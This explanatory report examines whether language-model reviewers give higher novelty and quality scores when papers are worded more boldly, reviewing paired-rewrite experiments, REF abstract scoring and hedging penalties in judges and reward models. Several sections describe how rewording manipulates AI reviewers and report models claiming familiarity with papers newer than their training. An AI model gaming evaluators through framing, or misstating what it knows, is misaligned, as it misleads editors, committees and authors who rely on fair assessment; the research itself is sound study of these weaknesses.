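# Why language models overrate claims of novelty, and how checking them against prior work can help

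## What is a novelty claim, and what does it take to verify one?

In peer review, experts read a research paper before publication and advise an editor or a conference committee on whether to accept it. Part of their job is to judge novelty, which means deciding whether the paper adds anything that earlier research did not contain. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write reviews, score published research and sort research ideas that other AI systems have produced. Several research groups have found that these models tend to give the same science higher marks when authors describe it as newer or more certain. Whether these higher marks are mistakes depends on what a judgement of novelty should measure.

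### What reviewers have to decide

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks its reviewers about quality, clarity, significance and originality. For originality, they consider whether the paper explains how it differs from previous work and cites the relevant contributions. A new combination of known techniques can count as original, as can an insight from testing existing methods, so the method itself need not be new. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has reviewers rate novelty separately from soundness and significance, with a further section on the relation to prior work.

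A reader can check much of a proof or a statistical analysis from the manuscript alone, but not a claim that nobody has done the work before. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty as the degree to which a paper introduces non-trivial findings relative to existing knowledge. Novelty therefore depends on the paper's prior work, meaning all the research that was public before it, whether or not the paper cites it. A paper that would have been new in 2019 could repeat known results if it first appeared in 2026.

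Critics of a paper's novelty need evidence too. NeurIPS tells reviewers who object to a lack of novelty to cite references and point to the existing mechanisms in them.

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) divides the reviewer's task into identifying what a submission adds to existing work, deciding whether that is enough to publish, and checking that the submission describes earlier research accurately. Overworked reviewers often skip these steps and write "not novel enough" without giving a reason. But in reviews of 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference, Afzal and colleagues found reviewers checking the relation to earlier papers themselves rather than relying on the submission's account. Because one member of the research team did the close reading, and only of papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length, the finding describes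 good reviewing better than average reviewing.

### How authors claim novelty

A novelty claim is an author's statement that a method, finding, dataset or problem is new. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, compiled 282 three-word phrases that signal a novelty claim, such as "report the first" and "a novel mechanism". They found at least one of these phrases in 17.5% of 98,820 journal article abstracts. The count misses claims worded in rarer ways, and some matches may not refer to the authors' own work.

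Four forms are common. Here is an invented example of each, for a system that answers questions with the help of a search engine:

- Being first: "We present the first system that decides for itself when to search."
- A contrast with earlier work: "Unlike SearchAll, which looks up every question, our system searches only when its confidence is low."
- A list of contributions: "We contribute a confidence trigger, a test set of 5,000 questions and a 30% cut in search costs."
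- A gap in the literature: "No previous study has asked when a model should search."

Some kinds of novelty claim are harder to check than others. One counterexample refutes a claim to be first, but no finite search can prove it. The same is true of a claimed gap in the literature, and even a real gap may exist only because nobody thought it worth filling. The contrast with SearchAll is easier to check, since a reader only has to open one paper. A list of contributions needs a separate check for every item, because a paper may combine a new dataset with an old method. For a similar reason, *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) sorts contribution statements into theoretical, methodological and results-based innovation. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides claims into problem, method, resource and result, and extracts between two and three claims from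 a typical research proposal.

Authors also choose a claim's framing, which is the wording, emphasis and certainty with which they present given scientific content. "We test a confidence trigger for search" and "We introduce a fundamentally new search paradigm" could describe the same experiments and results. Hedges, such as "may" and "appears", weaken a statement, while boosters, such as "clearly" and "invariably", strengthen it.

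### Claimed differences and verified differences

A reviewer can give credit for a bare claim of novelty, a claimed difference, or a verified difference. If the paper on the invented search system offers only "a novel framework", a reviewer who gives credit for that is crediting the bare claim. The sentence about SearchAll states a claimed difference, meaning what the authors say separates their work from a given earlier work. A specific fact about that earlier work could prove it wrong. If a reviewer reads both papers and finds that SearchAll does look up every question, the difference is verified, because someone other than the authors has compared the two works and confirmed it. If SearchAll turns out to have a confidence threshold in its fourth section, the claimed difference is false and earns no credit, however well the authors put it.

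Checking the claim against SearchAll doesn't show whether it is new relative to other papers. A third group may have published the same trigger two years earlier, and the authors may not have cited it. An earlier paper that already contains what a later one claims as new is called an anticipating paper. A full check therefore has to cover the works the authors discuss, starting from the sentences that mention those works (the citation contexts), and also the works they left out.

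A research proposal can cite the right earlier paper and still be wrong about how it differs from that paper. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write proposals after giving them an earlier paper that had already made the main contribution. Human annotators read 175 of these proposals. In 137, the proposal acknowledged that the earlier paper was relevant, but only 61 correctly credited it with that contribution. Seventy-one proposals claimed some other difference from the earlier paper. The annotators found that the paper already covered 37 of those claimed differences, confirmed 24 as real, and could not settle the remaining 10. At least half of the claimed differences were therefore wrong, though human authors may do better than the models did.

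Even a verified difference from earlier work may deserve little credit, so someone still has to judge whether it matters. For example, moving a confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 is a real difference, but most reviewers would consider it unimportant.

### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reviews or scores papers. In the simplest case, a program gives the model the paper's text and the review form or reviewer guidelines, and the model returns a written review and a set of scores. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. The models followed the conference's guidelines and scored each paper from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including originality. Four of them accepted nearly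 every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. The models were lenient, but we can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether they were lenient about novelty in particular.

A model in this set-up has two sources of information about prior work. One is the account given by the authors, who have an interest in the verdict and choose which earlier papers to discuss. The other is what the model retained from its training text, which researchers call parametric knowledge. This excludes papers that appeared after training ended, and recent papers are often the ones most likely to anticipate a new submission. When a model reviews older manuscripts, it may instead know about work that is too recent. King and Worthington (2026) point out in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*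 that the training data may include work that appeared after the submission, which no fair reviewer would hold against the authors.

Some set-ups give the model even less. One prompt in *NovBench* (2026), a test of how well language models assess novelty, has the model evaluate a paper using only the sentences from its introduction that describe its novelty. Another version adds earlier papers found by a search. Kousha and Thelwall write that scoring from abstracts "can detect originality claims without being able to verify them", and the same holds for any automated reviewer that has only the authors' own account.

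The obvious remedy is to let the system search for prior work. Many designs still don't, including four of the five automated reviewers that Phan and colleagues tested; only DeepReview retrieved literature. King and Worthington ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with and without search on 124 scholarly manuscripts. One version had the manuscript, the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools. The other had a purpose-built prompt and web access, and made an average of 12.4 searches per review. *OpenNovelty* (2026) goes further and bases every assessment on retrieved papers rather than the model's memory. Even when a system has the relevant paper, it can still compare the work incorrectly, as happened with the proposals in the experiment by Du and colleagues, where that paper was already supplied.

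### Where automated reviewers are in use

King and Worthington call the pilot at AAAI-26 the largest deployment to date. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) announced it in May 2025, before submissions to the conference doubled to more than 30,000. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the pilot, which ran from August to November 2025, in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in under a day, for less than a dollar per paper. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so any excess enthusiasm could influence decisions only through the text.

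The AAAI-26 system worked in stages, and only the stage that assessed significance could search the web. It was told to cite work published at relevant venues, which would tend to exclude an earlier preprint. In the survey that followed, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, but the most frequent complaint in the written comments was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact. People chose whether to answer, so these results may not be representative. But a test with planted errors also suggests that the system was weak at judging significance. The finished reviews caught 45% of the errors that Biswas and colleagues planted in that category, the lowest rate of the five categories, while a single simple prompt caught 26%.

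AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, again without ratings, and reviewers see the AI review only after they have submitted their own. ICML 2026 offered authors AI feedback before the submission deadline. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference kept this feedback entirely separate from peer review. NeurIPS (2026) set up an experiment that randomly assigns volunteers to review with or without a language model. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help if reviewers disclose it and also submit the assessment they wrote themselves. Much of the use is informal, and Phan and colleagues cite estimates that 17–21% of reviews at recent leading conferences involve some help from a language model.

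Research assessment is a second, less established use. Universities and funders often need to grade large numbers of published papers, and titles and abstracts are easier to process than full texts. Kousha and Thelwall analysed ChatGPT scores for 99,245 articles from the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research. Originality is one of the REF's three dimensions of quality, along with significance and rigour. The official grades did not depend on the ChatGPT scores, but Kousha and Thelwall expect decision makers to use such scores more. They give the example of departments that must assess a job candidate's publications without the time or expertise to read them properly.

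Automated reviewers also filter ideas inside "AI scientist" systems, which generate research ideas and in some cases run the experiments and write the papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the best known of these, The AI Scientist, as a pipeline for the whole scientific process. A novelty check in such a system determines which ideas receive computing time and human attention. Liu and colleagues surveyed 17 of these pipelines and found little agreement on how to check novelty. The AI Scientist runs up to ten rounds of literature search and rejects an idea if it judges it not to be new or reaches no decision by the end. CoI-Agent, by contrast, passes an idea as novel when a search returns nothing. ResearchAgent rates originality from 1 to 5 with no search at that point, and AI-Researcher picks the most novel of five ideas with its search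 tools switched off.

### What counts as overrating

An automated reviewer overrates a paper's novelty when it scores it higher than the paper's verified difference from prior work warrants. A high score is warranted if the difference matters, and a paper that exaggerates its novelty is not overrated if the reviewer discounts the exaggeration.

Du and colleagues have a measure that helps separate an author's overclaiming from a reviewer's overrating. For each claim in a proposal, a model rates from 0 to 4 how much novelty the wording asserts, and then how much is justified given the earlier paper. If the wording asserts 3 and the evidence supports 1, the claim has 2 points of what they call unsupported novelty. The author is responsible for those 2 points, but the reviewer overrates the work if its own score reflects the asserted 3 rather than the supported 1. The measure adds up the points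 over the whole proposal, counting claims that assert too little as zero.

Scores on real review forms have no such conversion, and experts disagree about how much a given difference is worth. Afzal and colleagues note that two independent committees at NeurIPS 2021 reached different decisions on 23% of the papers they both considered. An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by comparing two versions of one paper that differ only in framing. The verified difference is the same in both, so if the bolder version reliably scores higher, the wording is responsible.

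## Does claiming more novelty raise the score a language model gives?

Claiming more novelty raises the score on average, by a small amount that is sometimes enough to change a decision. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test so far, used language models to rewrite machine-learning papers so that they presented the same work more assertively or more cautiously. Averaged over five automated reviewers, the assertive versions scored 0.19 points higher than the originals on a 10-point scale, and the cautious versions scored 0.35 points lower. A larger experiment on expressed confidence also found that cautious wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them. Both experiments cover only machine learning. Evidence from other fields is observational, so it is much weaker support for a causal effect.

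### Novelty phrases in published abstracts

The evidence covering the most fields comes from Kousha and Thelwall's analysis of the REF articles. ChatGPT models had scored each article's title and abstract against the REF's criteria, on a scale from one to four stars. In all four of the REF's broad subject panels, abstracts that contained at least one of Kousha and Thelwall's 282 novelty phrases had higher average scores than abstracts that contained none. The gap ranged from 0.080 stars in health and life sciences to 0.106 in the social sciences.

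The gap was mostly in originality. One of the models, ChatGPT-5 mini, also gave separate scores for originality, significance and rigour. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 stars higher for originality, but only 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. In engineering, physical sciences and mathematics, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored slightly lower for rigour. Originality showed the largest gap in 30 of the REF's 34 subject areas. The four exceptions were all in the arts and humanities, where very few abstracts contained a phrase (between 11 and 57 per subject). If researchers who use these phrases did better research overall, the three scores should have risen together.

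In every panel, abstracts had the highest originality scores when they used phrases from two or more of Kousha and Thelwall's four families: claims to be first, words such as "novel" and "innovative", claims of a new contribution, and other novelty phrases. Scores also varied a lot by individual phrase. Abstracts containing "report the first" scored 0.348 stars higher than abstracts with other novelty phrases, while those containing "the first time", the most common phrase, scored 0.106 stars higher.

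These results don't show that the phrases caused the higher scores. Researchers have good reason to use such phrases more often when their work really is more original. If they do, ChatGPT would give these abstracts higher originality scores even if it ignored the phrases and judged originality perfectly from the description of the work. Length could also contribute, because a longer abstract has more room for a novelty phrase, and Kousha and Thelwall's earlier research suggests that ChatGPT rates long abstracts more favourably than experts do.

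Expert scores for the same articles would help to separate these explanations. If experts scored the articles that claim novelty no higher than the others, the wording would be the more likely cause. But the REF deleted its scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall used the average score of the articles from the same department. Within each subject, they ranked the articles by ChatGPT score and by departmental average, then compared each article's two ranks. In 33 of the 34 subjects, articles with a novelty phrase tended to rank higher by ChatGPT score than by departmental average, and the difference was statistically significant in 26.

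This comparison can't distinguish a fair scorer from a biased one. The department average is the same for every article in a department, however original, and even a fair scorer would rate an original article above that average. Kousha and Thelwall conclude only that ChatGPT may be sensitive to the phrases.

### The same paper in two versions

Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing versions of one paper that differ only in framing. In a paired-rewrite design, they instruct a language model to rewrite each paper while keeping its methods, numbers and findings. An automated reviewer scores each version separately, with no indication that other versions exist, and the experimenters subtract one score from the other.

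The result can depend on which two versions a study compares. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper's original text a 6, a bold rewrite a 6 and a cautious rewrite a 5. The bold rewrite gained nothing over the original, but framing made a one-point difference between the rewrites. Comparing a rewrite with the original shows whether authors would gain by changing their text. Comparing the two rewrites is better for detecting a framing effect, because any general effect of machine rewriting, such as smoother prose, should apply to both.

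In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied this design to 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, with 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote every paper twice, once to express more confidence, with fewer hedges and more words that stress certainty, and once to express less. In a sample passage, the original has "is challenging", the confident version has "poses a clear methodological challenge" and the cautious version has "appears challenging". Six models then reviewed the papers and gave each version an overall score from 1 to 10.

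All six models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 to 7.0 times as often. The table also shows how often the wording changed the verdict, counting any score above 4.5 as acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Ratio | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
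| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |

The ratios leave out ties, which were common. GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score for 72% of papers. Most differences were also small, and 85% of pairs, including ties, differed by no more than one point. Whether a small difference changes a decision depends on how close the model's scores are to the threshold. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL averaged around 7 and 8, so they accepted almost every paper in either version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged between 4 and 5, where a small shift changed the decision on more than a fifth of the papers. Gemini 3.5 Flash often changed its decision in both directions, partly because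 its scores vary widely even when it scores the same text again.

The models favored confident wording for both accepted and rejected papers, and the preference was statistically significant in every comparison except Gemini 3.5 Flash on rejected papers. Of three models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared with ICLR's human reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human scores, but it also had the strongest preference for confident wording.

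All six models gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, but only three gave them higher marks for clarity. This suggests that the models weren't simply rewarding clearer prose, as a reviewer reasonably might. Claude Opus 5 also rewrote each paper in two grammatical styles, one typical of native English speakers and one typical of non-native speakers. Four of the six models gave the native-style versions higher marks for clarity, but none showed a significant preference in the overall score.

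This second pair also works as a control for rewriting in general. The native-style and non-native-style rewrites changed more of the text, leaving 57% and 67% of sentences untouched, compared with 80% in the confident versions and 72% in the cautious ones. So the amount of rewriting doesn't explain why confident papers beat cautious ones.

### Confident rewrites against the authors' own text

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also had the six models review the unaltered papers. Every model gave the cautious versions lower scores than the originals, with differences ranging from 0.07 points (GPT-5.5) to 0.94 points (GLM 4.7).

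The confident versions did not reliably score higher. They scored 0.07 points higher with GPT-5.5 and 0.12 higher with Gemma 3, but 0.10 lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.55 lower with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference was not significant with Qwen3 VL or GLM 4.7.

Confidence probably didn't cause that last drop. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the unaltered papers an average of 5.29 and the confident versions 4.74, but it also gave the native-style and non-native-style versions about 4.7. Rewriting itself seems to have lowered the score by about half a point, whatever the style. This may be because every rewriting prompt included an instruction to remove all mentions of an appendix. The unaltered papers presumably kept theirs, and a reference to further proofs or experiments might reassure a reviewer.

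The native-style and non-native-style versions may therefore be a fairer baseline than the originals. The confident versions scored within about a tenth of a point of that baseline with all six models. The cautious versions scored lower than it with all six, by about 0.8 points with GLM 4.7. If so, almost all of the framing effect in the experiment came from cautious wording lowering the score.

Further tests with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash examined hedges and boosters separately. A program edited the existing rewrites using word lists and simple rules, leaving the surrounding text unchanged.

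- Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three models. The number of hedges rose from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the hedged version lower for 39% of papers and higher for 6%.
- Removing boosters from the confident versions mattered much less. Their number fell from 3.2 to 1.4 per 1,000 words, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly lower scores.
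- Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered scores with all three models, though one might have expected the opposite.

The third result may come from awkward text. The cautious versions kept most of their hedges, so an added "clearly" could end up in a sentence that already contained "may". Still, the result shows that boosters don't have a fixed effect on the score, and that an author can't raise it just by adding them.

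### Bolder and more cautious novelty claims

Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied confidence in general, while Li and colleagues varied the presentation of novelty more directly and compared it with other kinds of rewriting. They chose 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, so that weak and strong papers had equal weight. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each rewrote every paper along six dimensions, in two opposite directions on each. This produced 2,880 manuscripts, which five automated reviewers scored. Every rewrite started from the original paper, and they compared its score with the original's under the same reviewer and review instructions.

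The table gives the average change in the overall score across both rewriting models, all five reviewers and two sets of review instructions.

| What the rewrite changed | One direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and novelty | More assertive: +0.187 | More cautious: −0.353 |
| Reported evidence | More emphasis on comparisons: +0.289 | Less emphasis: −0.303 |
| Scope of the claims | Broader: +0.136 | Narrower: −0.289 |
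| Contributions | More prominent: +0.192 | Less prominent: +0.049 |
| Technical language | More formal: +0.142 | Plainer: +0.034 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More complex: +0.017 | Simpler: +0.006 |

Versions with assertive novelty claims therefore scored 0.54 points higher than versions with cautious ones, a difference second only to that for emphasis on evidence. The assertive version had the higher average score for 117 of the 120 papers, so a few unusual papers can't account for the difference. As the last three rows show, rewriting a paper to be plainer or simpler did not lower its score, so the reviewers weren't simply giving higher scores to sophisticated academic prose.

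Li and colleagues also measured the share of reviews that gave a paper 6 or more, the level that counts as acceptable on their review form. Assertive novelty claims raised this share by 4.8 percentage points and cautious ones lowered it by 7.2, a difference of 12 points. That could matter a great deal to a conference that used such scores as a filter. It doesn't mean that 12% of real decisions would change, because conferences also weigh other reviews and rank papers against each other.

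As in the confidence experiment, scores for the science fell more than scores for the writing. Under the standard review instructions, cautious novelty claims lowered the contribution score by 0.14 points and the soundness score by 0.10, but barely changed the presentation score.

### Differences between reviewers and between papers

The average hides large differences between models. The next table shows the changes under the standard instructions, for each reviewer and each rewriting model. (Stricter instructions lowered scores in general without consistently weakening the effect.)

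| Reviewer | Average score of originals | GPT-5.5 rewrites: assertive / cautious | Claude Opus 4.8 rewrites: assertive / cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | +0.12 / −0.25 | +0.10 / −0.48 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | +0.23 / −0.33 | +0.27 / −0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | +0.29 / −0.38 | +0.38 / −0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | +0.06 / 0.00 | +0.10 / −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | −0.15 / −0.47 | −0.06 / −0.50 |

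Claude Sonnet 5 gave lower scores even to the assertive versions. This doesn't show that it penalises overclaiming, because it marked down nearly every kind of rewrite, by an average of 0.22 points under these instructions. The assertive versions lost less than that and the cautious ones lost more, so Claude Sonnet 5 still scored assertive wording higher than cautious wording, as the other models did.

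GPT-5.5's scores changed least on average, but they were close to the acceptance threshold of 6. It gave 6 or more to half of the original papers and to 61% of its own assertive rewrites. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 6 or more to 98% of the originals, so its acceptance rate could hardly rise.

The gap between assertive and cautious versions also depended on which model rewrote the text. Under the standard instructions, it averaged 0.55 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and 0.39 when GPT-5.5 did. Models can differ in how they make a text assertive, so these experiments can't measure a single effect of assertive wording.

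Combining favourable changes did not always help either. When Li and colleagues asked for all six at once, Claude Opus 4.8's rewrites gained 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5's gained 0.03. Other groups have looked specifically for rewrites that raise scores, and Kousha and Thelwall summarise that work as showing that wording alone can raise them.

The direction of change also depended on the score the model gave the original. These are the average changes for novelty rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8 under the standard instructions:

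| Score of the original | Assertive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +0.73 | +0.74 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.37 | −0.29 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.23 | −0.84 |

Papers with low initial scores gained in both versions, and papers with high initial scores lost in both. Much of this is probably regression to the mean. A single review involves some luck, so a paper that got a 2 was probably a little unlucky and will tend to score higher next time whatever the wording, while the reverse holds for a paper that got a 9. The limits of the scale have a similar effect, because a score near one end has more room to move towards the middle. The gains at the bottom are therefore not good evidence that cautious wording helps weak papers.

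The gap between the two columns is more trustworthy, because luck in the original score affects both. It was more than half a point in every band except the lowest, where there was no gap. The result for that band is the least certain, because only 20 papers fell into it with any reviewer. When Li and colleagues grouped papers by human reviewers' scores instead, they found no consistent relationship between a paper's score and its sensitivity to wording.

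### Does caution cost more than boldness gains?

In Li and colleagues' experiment, cautious novelty claims lowered scores by nearly twice as much as assertive ones raised them. The average change over all twelve kinds of rewrite was close to zero, so this imbalance did not come from a general penalty for machine rewriting, which would have pulled both numbers down. Not every strong effect was imbalanced, since more and less emphasis on evidence moved scores by about the same amount in opposite directions.

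There is another explanation that is harder to dismiss, which is that the cautious rewrites went further. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted the words:

| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Confident | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cautious | 13.6 | 0.7 |

The cautious versions had nine times as many hedges as the originals. The confident versions changed less, adding only 1.3 boosters per 1,000 words and removing less than one hedge. The originals had few hedges to remove. The separate tests of hedges and boosters were also unbalanced, because they added about six hedges per 1,000 words but removed fewer than two boosters.

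These results therefore can't show that one hedge lowers a score more than one booster raises it. They do show that someone who already writes like a typical ICLR author has little to gain from sounding bolder, while someone who qualifies most findings could score much lower. Li and colleagues warn that automated reviewers may penalise appropriately cautious writing, and on this evidence that is a bigger practical worry than authors greatly raising their scores by boasting.

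### Might the different scores be justified?

One objection is that wording carries information. Authors know things that a manuscript doesn't show, such as how many attempts failed before an experiment worked. If they hedge more when they have doubts, a reviewer can reasonably trust a confident paper more. This is a strong objection to treating Kousha and Thelwall's results as evidence of bias, since ChatGPT was given only each paper's title and abstract.

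This argument is weaker for the rewriting experiments, where the hedges came from a language model that had no information about the research beyond the text. Those hedges were therefore not evidence of the authors' doubts. The reviewers could not detect this, and may have been following a rule that works fairly well on ordinary papers. But the rule fails once authors choose their wording to raise the score, or let a writing assistant choose it for them. It also gives credit for how a claim sounds even though the reviewer can assess the reported results directly.

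The second objection is that the rewrites changed the science. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to keep the strength and scope of every claim, but their sample passages show that it sometimes didn't. One original sentence states that a rewrite "should preserve" a paper's scientific content. The confident version changes this to "preserves", which turns a requirement into a statement of fact. Elsewhere, papers that "also differ" in quality become papers that "invariably differ". A careful reviewer could reasonably score such versions differently, but claims that go beyond the evidence ought to lower a score, so these changes make the success of the confident versions harder to justify.

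Drift in the cautious versions is the more serious problem, because a paper that claims less might deserve less credit. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured factual consistency with AlignScore, a program that rates from 0 to 1 how well one text supports the statements in another. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. When they deleted the hedges and boosters before comparing, the cautious versions rose to 0.935, so more than half of the gap came from the words the experiment was meant to change. Two other measures, one comparing general meaning and the other vocabulary, gave both versions scores above 0.99. Those scores are less reassuring than they look, because replacing "shows" with "may show" would hardly affect either measure.

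The best reply to this objection is the test in which a program added hedging words to the confident versions and left the rest of the text unchanged, so no result or method could go missing. Scores still fell with all three models. The hedges weakened individual claims but did not change the evidence for them.

Li and colleagues gave their rewriting models more freedom, letting them revise captions, tables and the interpretation of results as long as they kept the underlying methods, values and findings. The automatic checks covered citations, labels, figure files, code and supported mathematical environments, but could not detect whether a sentence's meaning had changed. Some of the 0.54-point difference may therefore reflect changes in substance. Most scores also came from a single review per manuscript, so the results for individual models are less certain than the overall average.

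Neither experiment changed novelty claims alone. Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed expressed certainty throughout the paper, including in sentences unrelated to novelty. Li and colleagues combined the assertiveness of novelty claims with that of claims in general, so their figures of +0.187 and −0.353 cover both. It is still unknown how much of the change came from a phrase like "the first system" and how much came from a firmer tone in the results section.

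## Why would wording change a model's judgement of novelty?

There are five plausible explanations, and several could be true at once. The model may have only the authors' account, or it may know too little about earlier research. It may have learned in training to treat confidence as a sign of quality, or to agree with the text it reads. It may also be lenient in all its judgements. Missing information explains why a model fails to catch a false novelty claim, but not why it prefers the bolder of two versions of the same paper. Learned habits of favoring confidence and agreeing with the text explain this preference better, although most of the evidence for them comes from models that judge short answers rather than research papers.

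### The model has only the authors' account

If this were the main cause, wording should matter most for claims that a reviewer can't verify from the manuscript alone, such as a claim to be first. It should matter much less for soundness, which a reviewer can largely check from the text. The effect should also shrink once the reviewer can read the earlier papers.

Many automated reviewers work only from the authors' account. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty recent models review ICLR 2027 submissions without web search, and removed everything from the reference list onward. When three of the models received the full text instead, 67 of 68 ratings stayed the same. That isn't surprising, since a reference list doesn't show what the earlier papers contain.

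Models also tend to repeat the limitations that authors state in their papers. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that reviews by language models were 4.5 times more consistent with these stated limitations than human reviews were. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) describes the same tendency in models asked to list a paper's limitations without any examples. A reviewer that relies on what authors say about their own work will repeat their admissions as well as their boasts, which may partly explain why cautious wording hurts a paper so much.

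However, a lack of access to earlier papers doesn't explain why bolder wording raises scores. A reviewer who can't verify a claim could just as well ignore it. In both rewriting experiments, cautious wording also lowered the scores for soundness, even though the evidence was in the manuscript. Wording can influence a model more when the model can't check prior work, but some other tendency must make it favour the bolder version. Neither experiment compared reviewers with and without access to earlier papers, so nobody knows how much of the framing effect depends on that access.

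### Its knowledge of earlier research has gaps

If a model overrated novelty because of gaps in what it retained from training, it would do so most for papers that repeat obscure work or work that appeared after training ended, and less for papers that repeat famous results.

Guo's memory tests show how uneven this knowledge is. Given only titles, Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct first author of 27 ICLR 2026 papers and never gave a wrong name. But Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, answered that it recognised papers that first appeared months after its release. A model's statement that it has or hasn't seen similar work is therefore weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 also accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it claimed to recognise, when 5 acceptances were expected, so claimed familiarity went together with a favourable verdict.

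Gaps in a model's memory can't produce the framing effect on their own, because the gaps are the same for the bold and cautious versions of a paper. But they probably do make the model overrate some papers regardless of wording. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's judgements of similar papers from before and after its training cutoff, which neither rewriting experiment did.

Having relevant knowledge also does not guarantee that a model will use it critically. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests language models in simulated legal consultations, found models accepting the client's version of events and using their legal knowledge to support it rather than test it.

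### Confident wording may have gone with good papers in training

Researchers with strong results can state them firmly. Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that stronger papers often have more polished and confident presentation. A model could learn this pattern from its training text and use confident wording as a proxy for quality. If so, hedges should lower its rating even when it correctly identifies the content as correct.

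Experiments on language models as judges of short answers support this prediction. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), five models used a reference answer to mark answers to factual questions as right or wrong. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording, but only 47.8% when the same answers contained a hedge such as "I'm not sure". The larger Llama-3-70B fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges based their marks on whether the answer was correct. Llama-3-8B also accepted slightly fewer correct answers (90.1%) when they contained expressions of confidence. So the models mostly penalised doubt and did not reward confidence, much as in the experiments on papers.

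In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same penalty in five reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to produce high-scoring ones. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

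They then looked for the source of the penalty inside the models. For each model, they averaged the internal activity over hedged answers and over direct answers, then took the difference. Removing that one component from the model's activity greatly reduced the bias with little loss of general accuracy. This suggests that much of the penalty comes from a fairly simple learned cue, as one would expect if the model used confidence as a shortcut.

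Some evidence suggests how training could create such a cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, human annotators had preferred it 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they had preferred it 65.5% of the time. In separate test pairs covering five such features, including length and vagueness, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Training seems to have turned a slight preference in the data into a much stronger one in the model.

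The penalty for hedging is well established, but its origin in the training data is still a guess, because confidence was not one of the five features and pairs of chatbot answers are very different from research papers.

Stock phrases for claiming novelty may also sway a model's judgement. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) suggest that models may reward "surface gap language", meaning text that is phrased like a research gap but has little substance. They based this on experts' comments about research questions that models had rated highly, and did not test it by varying the wording.

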